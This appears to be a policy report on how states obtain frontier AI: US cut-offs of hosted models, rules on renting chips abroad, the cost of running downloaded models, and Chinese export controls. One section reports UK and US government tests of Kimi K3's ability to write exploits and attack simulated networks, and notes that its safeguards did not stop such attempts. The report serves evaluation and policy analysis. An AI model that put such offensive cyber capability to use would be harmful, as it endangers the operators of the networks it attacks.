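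Access was therefore contentious when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European allies wanted the models for defence, and Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt to the new threats and could benefit from the same capabilities as its adversaries if it moved first. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the official programme was expected to barely mention the subject. G7 governments had already discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June. Chatham House warns that this would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. It also points out that restrictions on foreign access keep other countries' AI safety institutes from testing the models.

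The United States does not accept this kind of dependence for itself. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depend on. One week later, the government compelled Anthropic to disable an AI system that American allies depended on, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes.

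### American review before release

Foreign access also depends on a newer process that applies before a model is released. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the National Security Agency was to work out the details. The order calls the arrangement voluntary, and Just Security argues that the administration could not have made it compulsory without statutory authority.

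But companies have reason to treat the government's requests as more than suggestions. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI complied with a government request to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

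The rules are secret. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that mainly large companies had seen the text by then and most open-source developers had not.

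The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. An importing state can thus buy Fable 5.2 in December 2026 but may be unable to tell when it will get the next model or whether its own experts can test it first.

### Weaponised interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory that helps to explain this kind of power. Many global networks, such as those for bank messages and internet traffic, run through a few central hubs. A state with authority over a hub, and with suitable laws and agencies at home, can cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman call the use of either "weaponised interdependence".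 Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hubs are a few models and the cloud services that run them. They describe the June order as "a chokepoint being closed".

The order demonstrated the power that the theory describes, since one letter to one company ended access in every country within hours, despite its weak legal basis. But Farrell and Newman were mainly interested in how states coerce other states, and in June the US government asked nothing of the governments that lost access. It wanted Anthropic to change its safeguards, and Anthropic made the concessions. Allies lost access as a side effect, along with American customers. A future administration could use the same power to demand something from an ally, but that has not yet happened with a hosted model.

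The US could also gather intelligence from foreign use of American models, which is known as the panopticon effect. Every question a foreign official asks an American model passes through a company subject to American law. Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days and has agreed to report malicious activity to the US government. The published terms give American agencies no general right to read foreign customers' conversations, but a foreign ministry or an army has good reason to keep secrets out of those conversations.

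Coercion should also drive customers to look for alternatives, and there is some evidence of this. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points to three launches around the time of the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised its "borderless" access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls.

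Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to American policy. The marketing may well have been, but such a model takes more than a day or two to build, so at least the first two must have been in preparation already. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to over half in 2026. They published that figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the rise must have had other causes.

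European institutions kept asking for access to Mythos and accepted it when they could get it. They complained about American control and wanted alternatives, but continued to use American models.

A fuller exit could take much longer. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski expect similar duplication in AI. However, a navigation satellite stays useful for many years, while a European rival to today's frontier models would need billions of dollars in new spending every year to keep up.

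### Making access more dependable

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should import frontier AI because they need it and cannot build it themselves. But he thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for something so important, since young companies often change their prices and products. He distinguishes three risks: a supplier may raise prices or withhold its best version, it may ration access when computing power is scarce, or access may stop altogether.

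Leicht's main proposal is a national framework agreement with a major developer. The importing government would negotiate its own access and also set conditions for contracts between the developer and local companies. He considers the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States the closest example so far, but it has stalled. Such an agreement could hold down prices and reserve computing capacity, but it could not have kept Fable running in June, because a company cannot promise to disobey its own government.

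A guarantee against a cut-off would therefore have to come from the US government, perhaps as a standing exemption for allies or a minimum notice period. Leicht calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility, which should discourage any government from using it. That is probably true of a long cut-off aimed at an ally. But in June the US government accepted a short cut-off for everyone over a dispute with one company, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that assurances about such a technology can ever be fully credible.

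Using several suppliers is easier to arrange. A government can have its software built so that engineers can replace one model with another, which also helps it negotiate prices. This would have worked fairly well in June, when Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available and a customer that could switch quickly lost only the newest models' extra ability. It would work less well if the US government restricted all the best American models at once, and the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later were a step in that direction. To reduce that risk, a state needs a supplier outside the United States, which currently means using a Chinese model or a weaker one from another country.

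Hosting the model inside the importing state mainly helps when computing power is rationed. Customers cannot stockpile AI answers as they can oil, so those without local computing power are exposed to any sudden shortage. But a local data centre would not by itself have kept Fable or Mythos running, because the June order covered transfers within foreign countries as well as exports to them. Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy it controlled in Paris, as it did one in Virginia.

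The state would be safer if it held the weights and its own staff ran the machines, but developers that guard their weights closely have little reason to agree to this. Leicht suggests reserving high-security data centres, with suitable contracts, for the few uses that matter most to national security.

Leicht also recommends a fallback in case access is cut off completely. European countries could jointly support a weaker developer such as Mistral, or they could use a downloaded open-weight model. He warns governments not to force ministries and companies to use the fallback in normal times, because they would be working with worse tools every day to guard against a rare event.

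His last recommendation is that importing states gain counter-leverage by using their own strong positions in the AI supply chain and negotiating together. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Few importing states have anything comparable, and halting sales of such machines would take months or years to hurt American AI companies, while hosted access can end in an afternoon. Counter-leverage would therefore do little to restore access to a model that had just been cut off. It would be more useful beforehand, when it could give the US government a reason to offer an access guarantee and keep it.

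## Renting computing power abroad

A state that rents chips abroad can keep the model it trains after the contract ends, unlike a state that only has access to a hosted model. The state brings its own data and code, trains or adapts a model on the rented machines, and copies the finished weights home before the contract ends. The supplier provides the chips, electricity and network, and normally has no say in what the model learns.

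The customer still depends on the provider during training. The provider can stop a run before it finishes, for example if its government orders it to. But engineers save copies of the weights at regular intervals, so a customer that has moved its latest copy elsewhere loses only the work done since that copy was saved.

### The parties to a rental

Several companies can stand between the customer and the chips, and each party sees a different part of the rental. According to a New York Times report relayed by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL in Johor, southern Malaysia.

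| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The first buyer, the number of chips and their declared destination | Who rents the chips later |
| Data-centre owner | Its tenant and how much electricity the tenant uses | The tenant's customers and their software |
| Operator or reseller | The customer's account and payments, the number of chips and the hours of use | Who stands behind the customer, and any data the customer has encrypted |
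| Customer | Its own data, code and weights | Whether the operator has copied any of them |

The operator is best placed to report a large training run. It can often recognise one without reading any data, because thousands of chips run close to full load for weeks and constantly exchange results. But if the operator sells through a reseller, it may know only the reseller's name. The chip maker is even further removed from the customer, and its main power is to refuse the next shipment.

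### A gap in export controls

American chip controls mostly did not cover renting until November 2026. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a US licence to buy advanced chips, even for use in another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* notes that BIS, the US export control agency, confirmed this in May 2026. Alibaba therefore needed a licence to buy chips for its own cluster in Malaysia, but it could rent a cluster there from someone else.

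The gap came from BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud services, which also cast doubt on the June order against Anthropic. Under those opinions, selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The controls applied to the hardware, which stayed in Malaysia while the user worked from Beijing. This made sense when cloud customers mostly ran ordinary business software, but it let a company train a frontier-class model on chips it was not allowed to own.

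Congress has tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend export controls to foreign persons' use of items under American jurisdiction over a network, according to the official summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The House passed its own version 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee. It was still pending in mid-November, when Chinese companies feared it was gaining momentum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

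### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department acted before the Senate did, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is the main target, but the countries covered also include importing states such as Iran and Sudan.

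If a data centre takes on such a customer after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or risk losing future chip supplies. BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 200 of its newer B300s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two connected buildings.

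This limit is tight for frontier training but fairly loose for everything else. If 760 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, which is typical of large training runs, they would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model. The same chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that surprised American developers at the end of 2024, in about five months. A Chinese company could also rent a permitted amount in each of several unconnected data centres. It could use these chips to run experiments or serve users, but could not easily train one very large model on them, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly.

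The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. This exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. But recommenders can run on the same chips that train language models, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer uses the chips for, as well as who the customer is.

The rule controls the chips and makes the licence depend on who will use them, whereas the Senate bill treats remote use as an export in itself. The rule therefore does not affect a foreigner who sends questions to a hosted model. It also formally removed the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, so a foreign renter does not need a licence under that rule to take its own weights home.

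### What Chinese companies gained from renting

The best evidence that renting works comes from the companies the rule targets. A New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand found that companies with Chinese part-owners or customers had built at least 29 of them. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies involved in this business. The count of data centres shows how common such ties are, but not how many chips Chinese companies used or how much of the work was training.

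Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers including ByteDance and Tencent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, many times the new limit.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The rule may also delay Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027, although one of the sources said that American efforts to prevent distillation had already delayed it.

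These forecasts come from unnamed people, and a company that wants looser rules has a motive to exaggerate the damage. The behaviour of Moonshot and its rivals is at least consistent with the forecasts. Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad in the days before the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Still, the unnamed people predict that releases will slow, not stop, and Moonshot has a research team that few importing states could match.

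### What a training run costs to rent

Few developers publish how many chip-hours they use, but DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 gives 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. V3 is now well behind the frontier, but it is still a larger undertaking than most national model projects.

A B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November 2026, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. It performs about 2.5 times as many calculations per hour as an H800, so the same run would need about 1.1 million B300-hours:

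2.788 million ÷ 2.5 × $7.19 ≈ $8 million

With B300s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million B300-hours and cost roughly $200 million. To finish in three months, a state would have to rent nearly 13,000 B300s at once.

Both figures cover only the final run. DeepSeek's own count leaves out earlier research and experiments. If the final run is 10–23 per cent of the total computing cost, as it was at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, the V3-sized project would need $35–80 million of computing power and the larger one $0.9–2 billion. Neither total includes salaries, data, storage or the cost of running the model afterwards.

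The hourly price is also only a guide. Customers that commit to a year or more can usually get a discount. Those that need thousands of connected chips at short notice may not find them at any price. Index prices are more useful for small jobs, such as adapting a downloaded model.

Renting is a good way for a small state to do that kind of work. Adapting a model may take a few hundred chips for a few weeks, which is too short a job to justify building a data centre. Many governments have the money for a V3-sized project, but they also need people who can run it. Renting also lets a state try a larger project without owning chips that will be out of date in a few years. But it does not make training a frontier model affordable on a small budget.

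### Where the chips are and who owns them

Cloud companies sell capacity by region, meaning a group of data centres in one area, and many regions have no advanced AI chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorted countries into three groups by the chips that the largest cloud companies offered there. The "Compute North" hosts chips suitable for developing advanced models, the "Compute South" has older or weaker chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Deserts" have no public cloud chips for AI. An Oxford count published by the New York Times in June 2025 found AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations could use.

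A customer in a country without AI data centres can still rent computing power abroad, since a training run works just as well from a distance. But it loses legal control, because its data and unfinished model are subject to the law of the country where the machines are. If an American company owns the machines, US law applies too, wherever they are. Choosing a Malaysian or British provider avoids the problem of American ownership, but not the November rule, which covers advanced American chips regardless of who owns the data centre.

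The rule also makes it harder for some importing states to build their own rental industries. Because BIS considers the risk of diversion high, it now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, and American companies will probably control a larger share of the region's compute as a result. Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

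States that only want to rent computing power may benefit for a while, because the loss of several very large customers should leave more capacity for others. Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting a B300 chip fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, though the timing does not prove that the rule caused the fall.

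### Checking who the customer is

The November rule depends on data centres and chip exporters knowing their customers. They must check who owns each customer, directly or indirectly, as banks do when they open an account. An earlier rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) similarly requires the buyer to screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a wider system in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that controls on renting can be more precise than controls on selling chips, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time, which a government cannot do once it has allowed a sale.

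Simple checks catch customers who use their own names, such as a sanctioned company or a well-known Chinese developer. They work much less well against a shell company with local directors, or a reseller that buys a large block of capacity and divides it among clients. Each extra company in the chain makes it easier for the operator to say it did not know who the end user was. American export law partly addresses this by counting awareness of a high probability as "knowledge", so an operator that ignores obvious warning signs can still break the rule.

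The Southeast Asian rentals are a poor test of these checks because most appear to have been legal at the time, so the customers had little reason to hide. BIS now suggests that some earlier arrangements needed licences, but Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about them contestable. Better evidence will come after February, when Chinese companies will have to obtain licences, leave or disguise themselves.

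A customer can disguise its identity more easily than the size of its order. Only a limited number of providers can supply 13,000 connected B300s for three months, and they would want to know who was paying the $200 million. An order for a few hundred chips for a few weeks is ordinary. The checks should therefore work best against attempts to train a frontier model, and they will probably miss many customers who adapt an existing one.

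Cloud companies can object that strict checks send customers to less careful competitors. This is a serious problem if only American companies have to check, since a customer could move to a provider in Singapore or London and rent the same Nvidia chips. The November rule reduces the problem by applying to every provider that uses those chips. To avoid the checks, a customer would need a cloud that runs on Chinese chips, and China does not have enough of those for its own developers. Small customers have more choice because they can use older chips, which are plentiful and spread among many owners.

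## Downloading open-weight models

A state with a few hundred chips, rented or owned, can skip most of the training by starting from a model someone else has published. In early December 2026, the strongest model available for download was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests.

### What a download includes

Moonshot released the weights of the previous version, Kimi K3, in late July 2026. They are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, along with code for loading them and Moonshot's licence. According to the cloud company Thunder Compute, the licence lets users run the model internally and train it further, but products with more than 100 million monthly users must display Kimi K3's name. A ministry could therefore adapt the model for its staff without asking Moonshot.

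*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that users of a downloaded model do not have to send data back to the developer, and that the developer cannot alter or retire a copy already in use. Other companies can also keep and modify copies. On 14 August, for example, NVIDIA (2026) published a version of Kimi K3 compressed for its own chips, for use anywhere in the world.

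Downloading a model doesn't let a state repeat the work that produced it. Moonshot describes Kimi K3's design in some detail, but NVIDIA notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the training datasets, their size, or how it collected and labelled them. A state can train its copy further on new data, but it cannot rebuild the model from scratch with a few changes, and it has no easy way to check what the model learned from.

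A state that runs a downloaded model also has to fix the model's problems itself. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, and it advises users to set explicit limits on what the model may do. A ministry that downloads the model needs its own engineers for this work, much of which the supplier's engineers would do for a hosted model.

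### The chips needed to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot trained it to work with most of them stored at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes

The released files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because the storage format adds one 8-bit scaling factor for each group of 32 weights and some weights are stored at higher precision. The scaling factors alone bring the total to about 1.49 terabytes.

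All of this has to fit in the chips' memory, even though Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion weights to process each token. It divides most of its weights among 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them for each token, but the next token may need different ones.

A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (141 per chip), which is too little for the model. Two servers have 2,256 gigabytes, leaving about 700 for working memory, which stores data about each conversation. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the developers of popular software for running models, confirms that this arrangement works. A single server with eight of the newer B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes (288 per chip), which is also enough.

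That is the minimum for one copy, and a government would need many. Suppose a country has 500,000 civil servants, roughly as many as Britain, and each sends the model 20 requests in an eight-hour day. If each answer takes 30 seconds, a civil servant uses the model for ten minutes a day, about 2 per cent of the working day, so about 10,000 requests are running at any moment.

In vLLM's example settings, one copy handles up to 128 requests at once on AMD's chips. On Nvidia's, the limit is 32 with a technique that makes each answer about three times as fast, according to a user's post on Hugging Face. The government would need about 80 copies with the first setting and, despite the lower limit, only about 100 with the second, because faster answers mean fewer requests running at once. At eight chips per copy, that is 630 to 800 chips. Renting that many B300s at the late-November price of $7.19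 per chip per hour would cost $40–50 million a year.

This estimate is probably low. The limits are software settings rather than measured capacity, answers slow down when a copy serves many people at once, and demand has peaks. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for serious use, according to the hosting company Northflank. Above all, the estimate assumes short questions and answers. If a tenth of the civil servants each had an AI agent working all day, about 50,000 requests would be running at once. The government would then need at least 3,000 chips, which would cost about $200 million a year.

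A hosted service could still cost more. At 118 tokens a second, the ordinary speed in the same user's post, a 30-second answer contains about 3,500 tokens. Over 220 working days, the 500,000 civil servants would generate 7.7 trillion tokens, which would cost about $300 million at Anthropic's list price for Fable 5.2. But a large customer would get a discount and pay nothing when nobody used the service, whereas a government running its own copy pays for its chips day and night. Its own copy therefore saves money only if the staff use it heavily.

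Running the models would cost a small state relatively little. A civil service of 20,000 with the same habits would need 30 to 40 chips, which would cost about $2–2.5 million a year to rent. The state may well have more trouble finding people to operate the chips than paying for them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of the gap measure the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

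On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. A Mozilla report in September also put Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In October, before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, after testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

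It is less clear that the general gap is closing. Raschka puts the lag on the day of release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. Moonshot's lag has shrunk with each of its last two releases, but Meta's was almost as short two years earlier.

These comparisons also depend on the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so analysts should not use one set of benchmarks to measure models from different years. Analysts can also compare only models that are available to the public. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between an importing state's copy and the best existing AI is larger than any of these figures.

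For ordinary office work, a lag of a few months may not matter much. Kimi K3 has a rating of 1,686 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, compared with 1,747 for Claude Fable 5, according to the results Moonshot published with the model. If the ratings work like chess ratings, evaluators would prefer Fable's work about 59 per cent of the time. Kimi K3 was ahead at finding information on the web and further behind at operating a computer. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, but many of the scores, including those for GDPval-AA, come from outside organisations.

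### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before the weights came out.

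The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The second, The Last Ones, was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

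| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent | 76 per cent on average |
| ExploitBench flaws where the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

The average of 76 per cent comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which notes that the institutes did not name the American models included in that average. Kimi K3 did better than the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network on average.

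The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network when told to.

The American models were tested with their main safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on and would refuse much of this work. The table therefore overstates the advantage that an attacker with an ordinary account at an American company has over one using Kimi K3.

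The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

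Kimi K3 was therefore far behind the best closed models, but it could do something that only a few closed models had done before. Newspapers mostly reported the gap. The ability matters more to a government deciding how to protect its hospitals and town halls, because anyone can now download a model that has it, and nobody can withdraw that model.

In June, the US government cut off all foreign access to Mythos 5. By November, anyone could download Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI still judged that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, because the closed models had also improved. The new tests used only networks, so they don't show whether Kimi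 K3.1 Pro has also caught up with Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

### Who uses open-weight models

Nobody can count the governments that run downloaded models. Ministries can share a model file without the developer knowing, and a copy on a private network sends no usage data. The available figures measure things that are easier to observe.

One measure of open models' use is traffic at companies that run them for customers. Fireworks, an American host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Another is the Chinese models' majority share of OpenRouter's traffic. Both figures reflect the choices of software developers and businesses, and neither is broken down by country.

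Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the chatbot market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Its share was higher in Africa than in most other regions, though well below half. Most users are on DeepSeek's free hosted service, often in countries where American services are unavailable. The estimates therefore show where Chinese AI is popular but give little indication of who holds a copy of the weights.

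In the CNAS index, the closest thing to a count of government use, national models still most often start from Llama. Governments appear to have been slower than software developers to switch to Chinese models. They may be cautious, or many of these projects may just have begun when Llama was the obvious choice.

Price is one reason for developers to switch. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the model developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro did not get as far as the other models.

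### China's proposed export controls

Importing states can get new open-weight models only as long as a few companies are willing to publish them and those companies' governments allow it. In June and July 2026, China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of them said the limits might apply only to future models.

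The officials were worried about national security, especially what Anthropic's Mythos could do to Chinese software. A group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

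On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The controls would apply if a Chinese company installed such a model in a Malaysian government data centre, but not if Malaysian officials used it through the company's website.

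A large model would come under the proposed controls if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it had more than two trillion parameters (roughly the same as weights), or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. A model the size of Kimi K3 would exceed the parameter threshold. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) summarises these thresholds from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The government would also ban exports of models trained on what it classifies as "core data", and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

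The system looks fairly permissive in practice so far. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that open-source releases would get simplified licensing. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public consultation ran until 15 November. Within about a week, the CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gained the right to publish and license their models abroad. Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation.

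The proposal would still shift a decision from companies to the Chinese government. It would also favour hosted access, which would leave foreign governments as dependent on Beijing as American allies were on Washington in June. If Beijing later refuses registration for the best models, importing states will have to choose between hosted access to a current Chinese model and a copy of an older one.

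### The American dispute over Chinese models

American politicians disagree about whether the United States should allow Chinese models. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which could have made it illegal to download DeepSeek's weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, a narrower bill that members of both parties introduced that June, would keep such models out of federal agencies. Supporters of restrictions worry about security and dependence on a rival, and they also cite accusations that Chinese companies copied American models.

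American companies that use these models have reason to object to a ban, because they would lose a cheap alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban would also do little about the danger that the British and American institutes measured, since attackers abroad could still use the same files. A rule for federal agencies is easier to defend, because it costs the rest of the economy nothing and the government already decides which software its staff may use.

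Neither bill would bind a foreign ministry, but American policy can still affect which models the ministry runs. Many customers without their own chips use open models through American hosts, and a general ban would presumably end that service. The American exports program already excludes Chinese models from the packages it promotes. Washington could also make this exclusion a condition of chip licences, as it has done with other uses of chips in the Gulf. A state that runs Kimi K3 on Nvidia hardware therefore depends on China for its next model and on the United States for its next chips.

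The United States could also compete by publishing better models of its own. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, which governments can download, but it is about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's model. Pre-release review is less of an obstacle for open-weight models because the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover them (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). That could change, since an open American model as capable as Mythos would worry officials at least as much as the hosted Mythos did.

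### Old copies and new versions

An export control restricts the supplier before a transfer. Once thousands of people in dozens of countries have the same file, a government would have to find and delete every copy to withdraw it, and most of the holders are outside its jurisdiction. Accordingly, the Chinese proposal does not apply to technology that is already public. China has no authority over the version of Kimi K3 that Nvidia published, and if the United States ordered Nvidia to remove it, copies would remain on servers elsewhere.

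Woodward and Rogoyski describe open weights as a hedge that is "at once more capable and more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. The political risk is almost entirely that new versions will be withheld. Only the developer has a model before its release, so Moonshot could keep the weights of its next model to itself, or the Chinese government could tell it to, and foreign customers would have no file to copy.

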